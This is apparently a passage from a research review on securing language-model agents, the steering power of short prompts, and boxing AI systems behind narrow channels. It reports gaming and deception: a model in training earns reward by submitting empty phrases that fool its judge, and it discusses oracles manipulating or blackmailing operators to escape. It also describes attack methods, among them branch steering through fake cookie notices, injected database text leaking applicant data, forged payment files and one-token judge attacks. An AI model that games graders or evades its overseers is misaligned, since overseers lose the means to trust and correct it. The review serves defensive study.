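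Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They adapted CaMeL so that the privileged model writes a complete plan without seeing the screen. The model has to anticipate what might appear, so it includes many checks in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. Quarantined models look at the screen and answer each check with true or false, which determines which branch of the plan the agent follows. The average plan had about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with 4 branches and 5 tool calls in AgentDojo. On a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

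An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but can influence which steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their demonstrations, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The quarantined model identifies the advertisement as a cookie notice, which is an answer of the right type, and the agent follows the plan's existing branch for dismissing such notices. It clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

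The same click can log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's policies, which work best with tools whose effect is clear from their name and settings, such as one that sends an email to a stated address.

The researchers tried two other defences. One compares the quarantined model's report with the web page's underlying code, and the other asks a second, independent model to confirm the report. They also devised attacks that target each defence's weaknesses. They conclude that any defence against false values in this kind of agent will work only with some probability, even though the ban on new actions is strict.

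When the tools do have clear effects, designers can examine a plan's branches in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates a CaMeL plan into a finite set of states and has a program check every path through them before the agent calls any tool. For example, a company might forbid disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If some combination of answers would break that rule, the program reports the path and the privileged model rewrites the plan. The check treats loops as though they could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

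As with the aircraft networks, someone has to state the rule first. A rule about disconnecting computers refers to a particular tool, but what "do not click on anything harmful" covers depends on what is on the screen.

### What the guarantees say

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee of these designs more exactly as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select among the plan's branches but may not create new ones, so branch steering does not violate the guarantee.

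They also show that the guarantee can fail when agents work together. In their test, three agents used CaMeL without its optional policies. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and put the summary into a request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database reached a privileged model as trusted text. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own plan correctly.

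The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0 per cent with the remedy. The remedy lowered task success, but only modestly for the strongest models.

Noninterference, a stricter property, requires that changing the untrusted input changes nothing the system labels as trusted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a form of it in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* for every program in a small language they designed for writing agents. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer checks each step. Because language models are random, the theorem is about the probabilities of different results. It still allows untrusted input to affect whether a program finishes.

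Strict noninterference rules out the typed channels described so far, because they let untrusted text influence what the agent does next, even if only through a yes/no answer about a stranger's email. Garby and colleagues therefore include a command called "endorse", which relabels an untrusted value as trusted and leaves a visible record in the program. For example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject line of a reply. With n categories, the sender controls at most log2 n bits of the subject line. They also proved that endorsing untrusted values cannot cause secrets to leak, whatever the attacker writes.

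FIDES offers a weaker guarantee than full noninterference. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public message, but an observer may still infer something about the data from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues object that an attacker can exploit such indirect leaks efficiently. They found an example in CaMeL, which reruns a failed plan from a loop that its tracking of secrets does not cover. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks the plan, so each failure can reveal one bit. Most systems would tolerate a one-bit leak, but enough reruns can reveal the entire secret.

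*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. By this definition, an assistant can securely send its owner's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, which is its job even though it violates noninterference. The assistant would fail the test if it sent a password reset code from its memory.

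Dongol models a successful injection in a two-model design as a corrupted answer from the quarantined model. The attacker can choose how that answer depends on everything in the question, including secrets. This is a realistic way to model a false value. But Dongol's definition of security covers only leaks, so it excludes attacks that make the agent buy the wrong product or delete a file without revealing anything. An agent whose software refuses every tool call would also count as secure, so designers still have to measure task success separately.

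### When the task is to follow a file

Sometimes the user asks the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted text. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a bill or letter and make the payment it describes. The payee and the amount have to come from the file, and no restriction on their types can distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

Garby and colleagues encountered this case when testing an agent written in their language. They ran 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each on three models, repeating each combination three times. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs, both with the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. The agent's program had endorsed the details from the file, which it had to do to carry out the task. Removing the endorse command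 blocked the attack but also made this kind of task impossible. In the tests without attacks, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

The comparison with CaMeL shows the same tension. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. The new agent completed 36 with its tracking on throughout, but relied on endorsements to do so.

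In one CaMeL failure, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which could not see the file, wrote a plan with a branch for each available tool and used the file's contents to select which ones to run. The agent kept to the plan fixed in advance, so control-flow integrity held. But the plan offered every tool as a menu choice, and with the policies off, whoever wrote the file could choose any of them.

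CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks in which a document directs a payment. Costa and colleagues say that most of the failures they examined were intended, including many banking tasks that FIDES blocks because they involve following instructions in a file. Garby and colleagues regard this kind of fraud as a limit of any defence that tracks where data came from, since stopping it would require judging what the file means. As a safeguard, their privileged model decides what to endorse before it has seen any untrusted data, though they acknowledge that nothing prevents it from endorsing too freely.

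Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide online and follow it, and the agent finds a malicious guide. They argue against blaming the user, because the request is ordinary and users can't reasonably be expected to foresee every way it could go wrong. Their system runs additional checks when untrusted data is about to influence a sensitive action.

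An agent can fall back on asking the user to approve the action, as CaMeL can when a recipient is unknown. CaMeL's designers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because people have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approval requests. Willison expects that many users would approve everything.

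## How far a few words can steer a language model

Typed channels suit jobs whose inputs can be expressed as numbers and menu choices. Many products need free text, so their designers often limit its length instead. Even a short field allows more strings than anyone can test, so a length limit supports a safety claim only if short texts have little influence on the model. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, provides a way to measure that influence.

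### Reachable outputs

Take a passage of text, x₀, and let someone add up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such addition can make the model produce. If u is the added text and f gives the model's output at temperature zero, then

R_k(x₀) = { f(u + x₀) : u has at most k tokens }.

A length limit of k tokens keeps the model safe on this passage if R_k(x₀) contains nothing unacceptable. Counting the possible prompts doesn't help show this when the output is a single token. The Falcon models, for example, have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so adding one token allows as many prompts as there are possible outputs.

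Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied the reachable sets of three open models from 2023: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt that would make it the model's most likely next token.

For prompts of one to three tokens, their program tried every token in the vocabulary directly before the passage, kept the best one, then did the same for the position before that. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 or 10 tokens, it started with random tokens and repeatedly swapped some of them, using the model's internal calculations to estimate which swaps would help. The longer searches took about two minutes each on the smaller models.

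The table gives the share of cases in which the program found a prompt of ten tokens or fewer that worked.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

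The first row is the least surprising, since these models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text. The second row pools all 75 targets for 25 passages (ten for the largest model), so it doesn't show that each target was reachable that often.

The third row matters most for safety, because designers worry about outputs that a model does not normally produce. The program reached just under half of these targets. Adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, and a target's original rank poorly predicted how long a prompt it needed. A few added tokens may therefore be enough to produce an output that almost never appears in ordinary use.

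These figures are minimums, because a better search might succeed where this one failed. In the first two tests, each extra token cut the share of failures by a roughly constant proportion. The results give no sign of a length below which prompts are harmless.

### A limit from self-attention

Researchers need a proof to show what short prompts cannot do. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for self-attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. At each position, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) derived from all the tokens. Each token added to a passage can take only a limited amount of weight away from it.

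Let g be the total weight of the passage's own tokens at one position, before the layer scales the weights to add up to one. Each added token has an unscaled weight of at most e^a and supplies a vector of length at most c. After scaling, k added tokens therefore have at most ke^a/(g + ke^a) of the weight, and the passage keeps at least g/(g + ke^a).

Now choose a target output. Let p be the length of the part of the passage's own output that is perpendicular to the target. The added tokens have to cancel this part, and they cannot do so if

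p × g/(g + ke^a) > c × ke^a/(g + ke^a), which simplifies to p > kce^a/g.

In the paper's notation, c = σ_v M_u and a = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x/√d_key. Each σ is the largest factor by which one of the layer's three weight matrices can stretch a vector. M_u and M_x are the maximum lengths of the added and original token vectors, and d_key is the number of entries in the vectors that the layer compares to set the attention weights.

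Suppose g is 10, e^a is 2, c is 1 and p is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.2k, where k is the number of added tokens. With four tokens it equals 0.8, so the target is unreachable. With five it equals 1.0, and the theorem no longer rules the target out. The target may still be unreachable, because meeting the theorem's condition doesn't guarantee that a target can be reached.

The theorem covers a single layer, but a language model stacks many, with other nonlinear steps between them. Bhargava and colleagues call extending it to a whole model an open problem. The limit can also be very loose, because *a* appears in an exponent and is calculated for the worst possible alignment between tokens. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, still pairs lower bounds from prompt searches with upper bounds for self-attention alone. The gap between these bounds leaves open whether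 any ten-token prompt can make a given model do a particular harmful thing, which is what a designer would want to know.

### Tipping a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach prompt length through probability. They treat a model's text as a mixture of two sources, a badly behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α:

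P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α small but, they assume, not zero. A prompt s then changes the balance in the way that evidence changes a belief under Bayes' rule. The odds that the model continues like the bad source become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each sentence that is much more typical of the bad source raises these odds. If each one multiplies them by about e^β, the odds become even after roughly (1/β) ln(1/α) sentences.

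The theorem scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and assumes that the bad source averages γ or worse, where γ is negative. Some prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Because α enters through a logarithm, extra safety training buys little. Making bad behaviour 1,000 times rarer adds 6.9 to the bracket, which at β = 5 is 1.4 sentences.

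Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 1.1 to 6.7 sentences. A 256-character field holds two or three ordinary sentences, which is within that range.

The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, another 2023 model. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so to stand in for it they fine-tuned a copy to show the negative side of a trait they call agreeableness. They then fed sentences written by the copy to the original. Using a fitted curve, they estimated that the original's behaviour would turn negative after three sentences, which was close to the observed result. Adding a standard instruction to behave well at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

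### Whether a cap follows

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory", but their theorem doesn't establish that. It gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, and they acknowledge that shorter ones may work too.

Proving that a cap is safe would also require assuming that no permitted sentence can multiply the odds by more than some factor e^B. After n sentences, the odds could then be at most α/(1 − α) × e^(Bn). If log(1/α) is 20 and B is 5, the odds after three sentences are at most about 0.7 per cent. If B is 20, a single sentence could make them even. With this assumption, the mixture argument does limit the model's behaviour, but a designer can calculate the limit only if they know B.

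The experiments estimate β, an average over sentences that a badly behaved model happened to write. An attacker would look for the most effective string that fits in the field, and the experiments don't measure how far that string could steer the model. The four-token prompts that reached some of Falcon's least likely tokens suggest that its effect can be much larger than the average. Sentences also vary in length, so a character limit doesn't give an exact limit on n.

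The theorem makes other assumptions that may fail. The bad source must stay bad whatever the prompt, and each new sentence must keep distinguishing it from the good source. α must also be above zero, so the theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely. The score covers only the model's next sentence.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used further training to suppress a behaviour in small models, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. A formula based on the same kind of updating predicted when the behaviour would return. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to some attacks that used text and images, and the curve predicted the success rates of held-out attacks. But a curve fitted to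 known kinds of attack can't rule out a more efficient kind.

A limit on each message is even weaker if the conversation can continue. Wolf and colleagues show that a user can spread the prompt over several turns. The user has to write more in total to offset the model's well-behaved replies, and the extra amount grows with the length of those replies. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one also helps only a little. Choosing from 100 answers raises the required prompt length by (log 100)/β, or 0.9 of a sentence when β is 5.

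### Very short inputs to newer models

Longer attacks tend to be stronger. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request to stop the model refusing it. They trained five open models to refuse despite strings of 20 tokens, and this cut the success of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30 per cent. So a length limit removes some of the stronger attacks, and training can weaken them without a limit. But *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful additions that averaged fewer than three tokens, not counting the harmful request itself.

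Even one or two words can mislead a language model that grades answers. Developers often use such a model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another model. The judge receives a question, the correct answer and the submitted answer, and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in such judges that was discovered when a training run collapsed. The model in training had begun to submit only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

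The researchers then submitted ten nearly empty answers, including a colon and a blank space, to judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by the researchers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

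Claude's worst result came from a single blank space, which any length limit that allows an answer would have let through. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the submitted answer. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. When they left the question out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average error on school arithmetic fell from 87.6 per cent to zero.

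The retrained judge improved because the researchers added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to its 160,000 training examples. It still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. The retraining changed how the model responded to short inputs but did not narrow the input channel.

### From one token to a long answer

When a language model acts as a judge and answers only yes or no, steering that one token steers the decision. The same is true when an agent picks one tool from a list. Most answers are longer, and Bhargava and colleagues left longer answers, conversations and agents to future work.

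Counting bits is more useful for long outputs. Ten tokens from Falcon's vocabulary carry 160 bits, but specifying a particular 100-token answer takes 1,600, so ten tokens can select only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that dictating the exact output of a small model (70 million parameters) took about eight input tokens per output token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would need 800 input tokens.

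Fort gained far more control over the output by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes from each token, than by altering the tokens themselves. Controlling one token's activations was enough to determine about 24 output tokens. Some systems pass images or retrieved documents to a model directly as activations, and a limit on typed characters doesn't restrict those inputs.

Attackers rarely need exact wording. The attacks that Fu and colleagues studied search for a string that makes the model open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a guide", and the model then writes the rest. A single word can also control a long answer if the model has been trained to respond to it that way. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 paper, researchers taught a Gemma model a new word meaning that it should meet a stated length. In their test, the model never complied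 when asked in ordinary words for answers of 400 to 1,000 words, but it often did when the request used the new word.

Ordinary requests steer long answers much less reliably than one might expect from the one-token results. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked small models from 2025 for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. None of the three main models could reach every level within five turns without examples, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could when given five examples. Control improved with size, but even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

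Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many random inputs are needed to find the outcomes a model can reach. If the only outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", 368 inputs are enough to reveal, with 95 per cent confidence, any outcome that occurs at least 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs tested. It suits a form that honest customers fill in, but it doesn't cover attackers, because they choose inputs that a random draw would almost never produce.

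Newer models may be easier to steer over long stretches. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) measured whether instructions could change the form of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, such as by having it number its sentences or write in Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B scored between 0.00 and 0.23 on eight such instructions, and GLM-5.2 between 0.23 and 0.81. These tests concern style, so they don't show how easily a short text could redirect a model towards harm.

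A short text can steer an agent by pointing to something longer, such as a web page or a program, instead of describing the whole course of action, as the line numbers sent to the bug-fixing agent did. This is why the title of a bug report can be long enough for an attack.

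## Boxed AI systems and overseers that read only short messages

Years before companies put language models into products, some researchers proposed narrow channels as a way to control AI systems far more capable than people. They wanted to protect people from the systems themselves, so their proposals restricted what a system could send out as well as what it could receive. A company that limits the length of a form field, by contrast, is trying to stop an attacker from steering its model.

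### What goes in and what comes out

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably for barriers that stop an AI system from tampering with its own tests, taking over more computing power or breaking into other computers. They propose containment as a temporary measure during testing, while developers find out whether a new system has sturdier protections, such as a willingness to let its makers correct it.

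Limits on incoming information deny the system facts it could use against its operators, such as which tripwires are in place. Tripwires, which Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are monitors that shut a system down if it appears to behave dangerously. Babcock and colleagues warn that a system might try to get round them, and suggest barriers that would also keep it from learning which ones exist.

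Limits on outgoing information protect the people who read the output. In what Babcock and colleagues call heavy containment, the system cannot send a message complex enough to manipulate anyone. Even a tripwire's alarm may have to leave out details of what happened, presumably because the system could use them to send a message to the staff.

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explain that even a perfect box around an oracle is not enough, because its answers change what people do. Citing a 2012 paper that Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, they list manipulation, blackmail, bribery and feigned goodwill as ways an oracle might gain its release. They also mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and, surprisingly often, talked another into releasing it. The games are weak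 evidence about real systems, but they give no reason to think that human gatekeepers are reliable.

Only the limits on incoming information narrow the input channel. The protection they give depends on how much a capable system can infer from a little data.

### A message from the stars

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) tells a story in which people are the boxed system. On an imaginary Earth, where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. Scientists read the changes as ones and zeros. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests that each stretch of that length is a row of a picture. The message stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, or 256 rows of 512 groups.

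After years of study, the scientists are left with two theories. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops by fixed local rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as the scientists expect. They eventually conclude that they live in a computer simulation run by rather slow-witted creatures, and they learn enough about those creatures to deceive them and escape.

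Yudkowsky wrote the story for people who say that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. He agrees that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but this limit is very high. Twenty bits could in principle single out one theory among a million, and an uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam picture holds over 7 million bits. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

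The scientists in the story also have a lot of time. Half a billion of their years pass in three of the creatures' days, so the ten years between grids are about five milliseconds for the creatures. Limiting the size of a message does not limit how long a fast system can think about it.

### What a falling apple leaves open

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim about the apple. titotal concedes that the first few pictures would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turned slightly between two pictures, the superintelligence might infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third picture would let it start thinking about acceleration. But the gains shrink quickly, and the 21st frame adds little to the first 20.

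The frames also fit many theories. Two apples dropped side by side fall together without visibly approaching each other, because the attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. For a viewer who knew nothing of the Earth, the simplest conclusion would be that apples don't attract each other. The fall would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground exerted a constant force on everything. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the system would have to postulate an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture.

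General relativity is harder still to infer. Part of the evidence for it was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found through very precise observation. A commenter on the post suggested that general relativity might count as the simpler theory, since quantum physics nearly implies it. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is easier to compute, and that Yudkowsky himself, in the passage, expects it to rank higher.

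Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity would be under consideration, while titotal mainly disputes that the frames would make the theory likely. Both accept that no amount of unrelated data can settle a question.

titotal's argument helps the designers of a box when they want to hide a specific fact. If nothing the system receives varies with that fact, the system cannot learn it. Counting the bits the system receives gives a weaker assurance. Suppose the system must work out which of 1,000 equally likely cities its operator lives in. One choice by the operator from a menu of eight carries 3 bits and leaves at least 125 possible cities on average. Four choices carry 12 bits, which could identify the city if the operator's choices happened to depend on it.

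After training, however, a language model's weights already contain a great deal of information about physics, computers and people. titotal acknowledges that a real advanced system would be far less constrained than the one in the example. Narrowing a trained model's input can hide an operator's name or today's date, but it can't remove general knowledge.

### Splitting a question among overseers

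Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, proposed narrow inputs for a different purpose. In his broader plan, iterated amplification, an overseer answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the same overseer. The first overseer is a person. Developers train a model to imitate the group, build a new group from copies of that model, and repeat.

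If one copy in a million goes wrong by chance, the rest can correct it, but a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will also persuade the others that read it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls such an argument an attack. His remedy is to have overseers read only simple messages. The group splits a large question until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. Overseers can refer to a text by a label and pass it on unread, much as the privileged model in a typed-channel design handles an email.

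For example, suppose someone asks whether the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms on the American plains, caused the Great Depression.

1. Overseer A receives "Did [x] cause [y]?", with only the labels x and y, and asks when each began.
2. Overseer B receives "When did the Dust Bowl begin?" and answers "the early 1930s".
3. Overseer C receives "When did the Great Depression begin?" and answers "1929".
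4. Overseer D receives "Did the early 1930s come before 1929?" and answers "no".
5. Overseer A receives "[x] did not begin before [y]" and concludes that x did not cause y.

No overseer has read the whole question, and none would have read a whole page of manipulative argument if the person asking had added one.

The pieces must also be simpler than the question in some measurable sense. Christiano imagines a random source of ordinary questions. If it produces a question Q with probability µ(Q), the question's complexity is

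k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. By this measure, a long but common question can be simpler than a short string of random letters.

Half the time, the source picks a question at random and then picks one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion Q′ therefore has probability

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N,

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to it. Suppose N is 16 and 1,000 equally common questions lead to "When did [x] begin?". That subquestion is then at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as common as any one of them, which makes it about 5 bits simpler. If only ten questions led to it, the formula would not show that it was simpler at all. A split helps most when the piece reveals little about the whole. Christiano is sure that this is not the right definition of complexity and expects that someone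 can find a better one.

### How small is small enough

The plan works only if the simplest pieces are simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would contain no attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed person. He feels quite unsafe assuming this for 10^30 questions, and he doesn't know where between the two numbers attacks would appear.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls an overseer restricted to a finite set of messages a low-bandwidth overseer, and translates Christiano's two numbers into message sizes:

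| Kind of message | 10^8 possible messages | 10^30 possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | about 27 | about 100 |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 levels each | 6 | 24 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Random lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

People could test for attacks at the lower figure of 10^8 messages. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds during working hours produce about 2 million a year. Christiano expects people who are looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, so a year of this work could find as many attacks as 100 million random questions. If the overseer is a model, a computer can test it on all 10^8 messages in about 28 hours at 1,000 a second. Testing 10^30 messages would take about 3 × 10^13 years even at a billion a second.

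Christiano's numbers are guesses about people, and models may be easier to mislead, as the judge models were when they accepted a blank space as a correct answer. Testing every possible short message would at least find a fault like that. The bug-fixing agent's handoff is too long to test this way, at about 187 bits, which is also well beyond the size that worries Christiano.

Saunders points out that because the set of messages is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. Anyone who doubts that such a table could do a task, even when consulted many times, should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. The bank with eight approved answers could also use a table, but its entries are final, while an entry in the overseer's table can call for further lookups. Christiano hopes that enough lookups would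 produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

Testing the table would not be enough to show how the trained model behaves, because that model learns from examples of the group's work and answers whole questions itself. It may respond badly to an input that the overseers would have handled well.

### Skills that don't survive the split

Some human abilities work only on a whole task. A fluent speaker can translate a French sentence but can't write down everything they use to do it. The French word "avocat" means either "lawyer" or "avocado". An overseer who sees only that word can ask another overseer whether the sentence is about a court or a kitchen, but there are too many such cues to ask about them all. Christiano accepts that translations will get worse. After enough rounds, he writes, the system may know no French at all and only be able to recommend that the user consult a dictionary.

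Christiano considers this tolerable if the system can learn to use outside help, such as human translators. But their answers are new input from outside, so the system has to weigh their value against the risk that they contain an attack. He acknowledges that this separates the problem from the system's training but doesn't eliminate it.

Christiano is more hopeful about splitting up image recognition. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The argument continues down to a single pixel, which is all the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano thought that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that overseers could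 follow the same steps in reverse to classify an image. Three rounds are very little evidence, though, and the reverse looks harder because the debaters start with the whole picture and know which claims to make, whereas the overseers would have to find the ear among the pixels.

Saunders concludes that with low-bandwidth overseers, the AI would no longer learn to reason from people in the usual sense. People would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, even for philosophical questions they now answer using judgement. A high-bandwidth overseer, who might spend between 15 minutes and a day on an input, would keep more human skill, but one corrupted copy could easily corrupt others. Saunders became more nervous about whether Christiano's plan would work after realising that it relies on low-bandwidth overseers.

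### Harmless pieces that combine badly

The group can also misbehave even when every overseer behaves well. Suppose the question is what the system should do for its user, and one overseer splits it into "What does the user want?" and "What action is best according to those values?". Each question looks harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for a rough description of the user's values, including any mistakes in it, and no one checks with the user at any step. Christiano gives this as an example of harmful behaviour arising by accident from innocuous steps.

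Vetting each message cannot prevent this, because the harm comes from the order in which the overseers use the answers. The input premise and the response premise can both hold for every overseer while the group's final answer is unacceptable. Christiano thinks overseers would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and that this requires progress on an unsolved theoretical problem. He also worries that some patterns might spread through the group because they are good at spreading, though he expects the methods that protect individual overseers could probably deal with them too.

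### Oracles with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke encountered a similar problem with combined messages when they restricted a system's output. They deliberately assume the worst about an oracle, that at least one possible answer would lead to its release and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. A sufficiently capable oracle would then choose such an answer. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no".

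If the operators want more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. That estimate is as uncertain as Christiano's guess about the simplest attack.

Suppose an oracle must choose which of five listed companies' shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (5 − r)/4, where r is the chosen company's actual rank, so choosing the best company earns 1 and choosing the worst earns 0. The oracle can't write a persuasive essay, but if investors hear its answer and buy the shares, it has partly caused the result it predicted. The researchers therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it.

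The reward must also depend only on the current answer. If later rewards count too, the oracle has a reason to spread a dangerous message over several answers, each safe on its own. Using several oracles can create the same incentive. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle has 32 permitted messages, so the operators vet 64 in all, but they may receive any of 1,024 combinations. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding the first half before running the second oracle, but this works only for questions whose halves can be checked separately.

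Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of an answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true result and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true result, o is the prediction, and S is a score that favours accuracy. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets a reward only when it has no readers.

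Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions influenced the profits. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned what profits would be if nobody saw its forecast. The safety argument also assumes that training produces a system that pursues this reward and nothing else, and the size of the channel has no bearing on whether it does.

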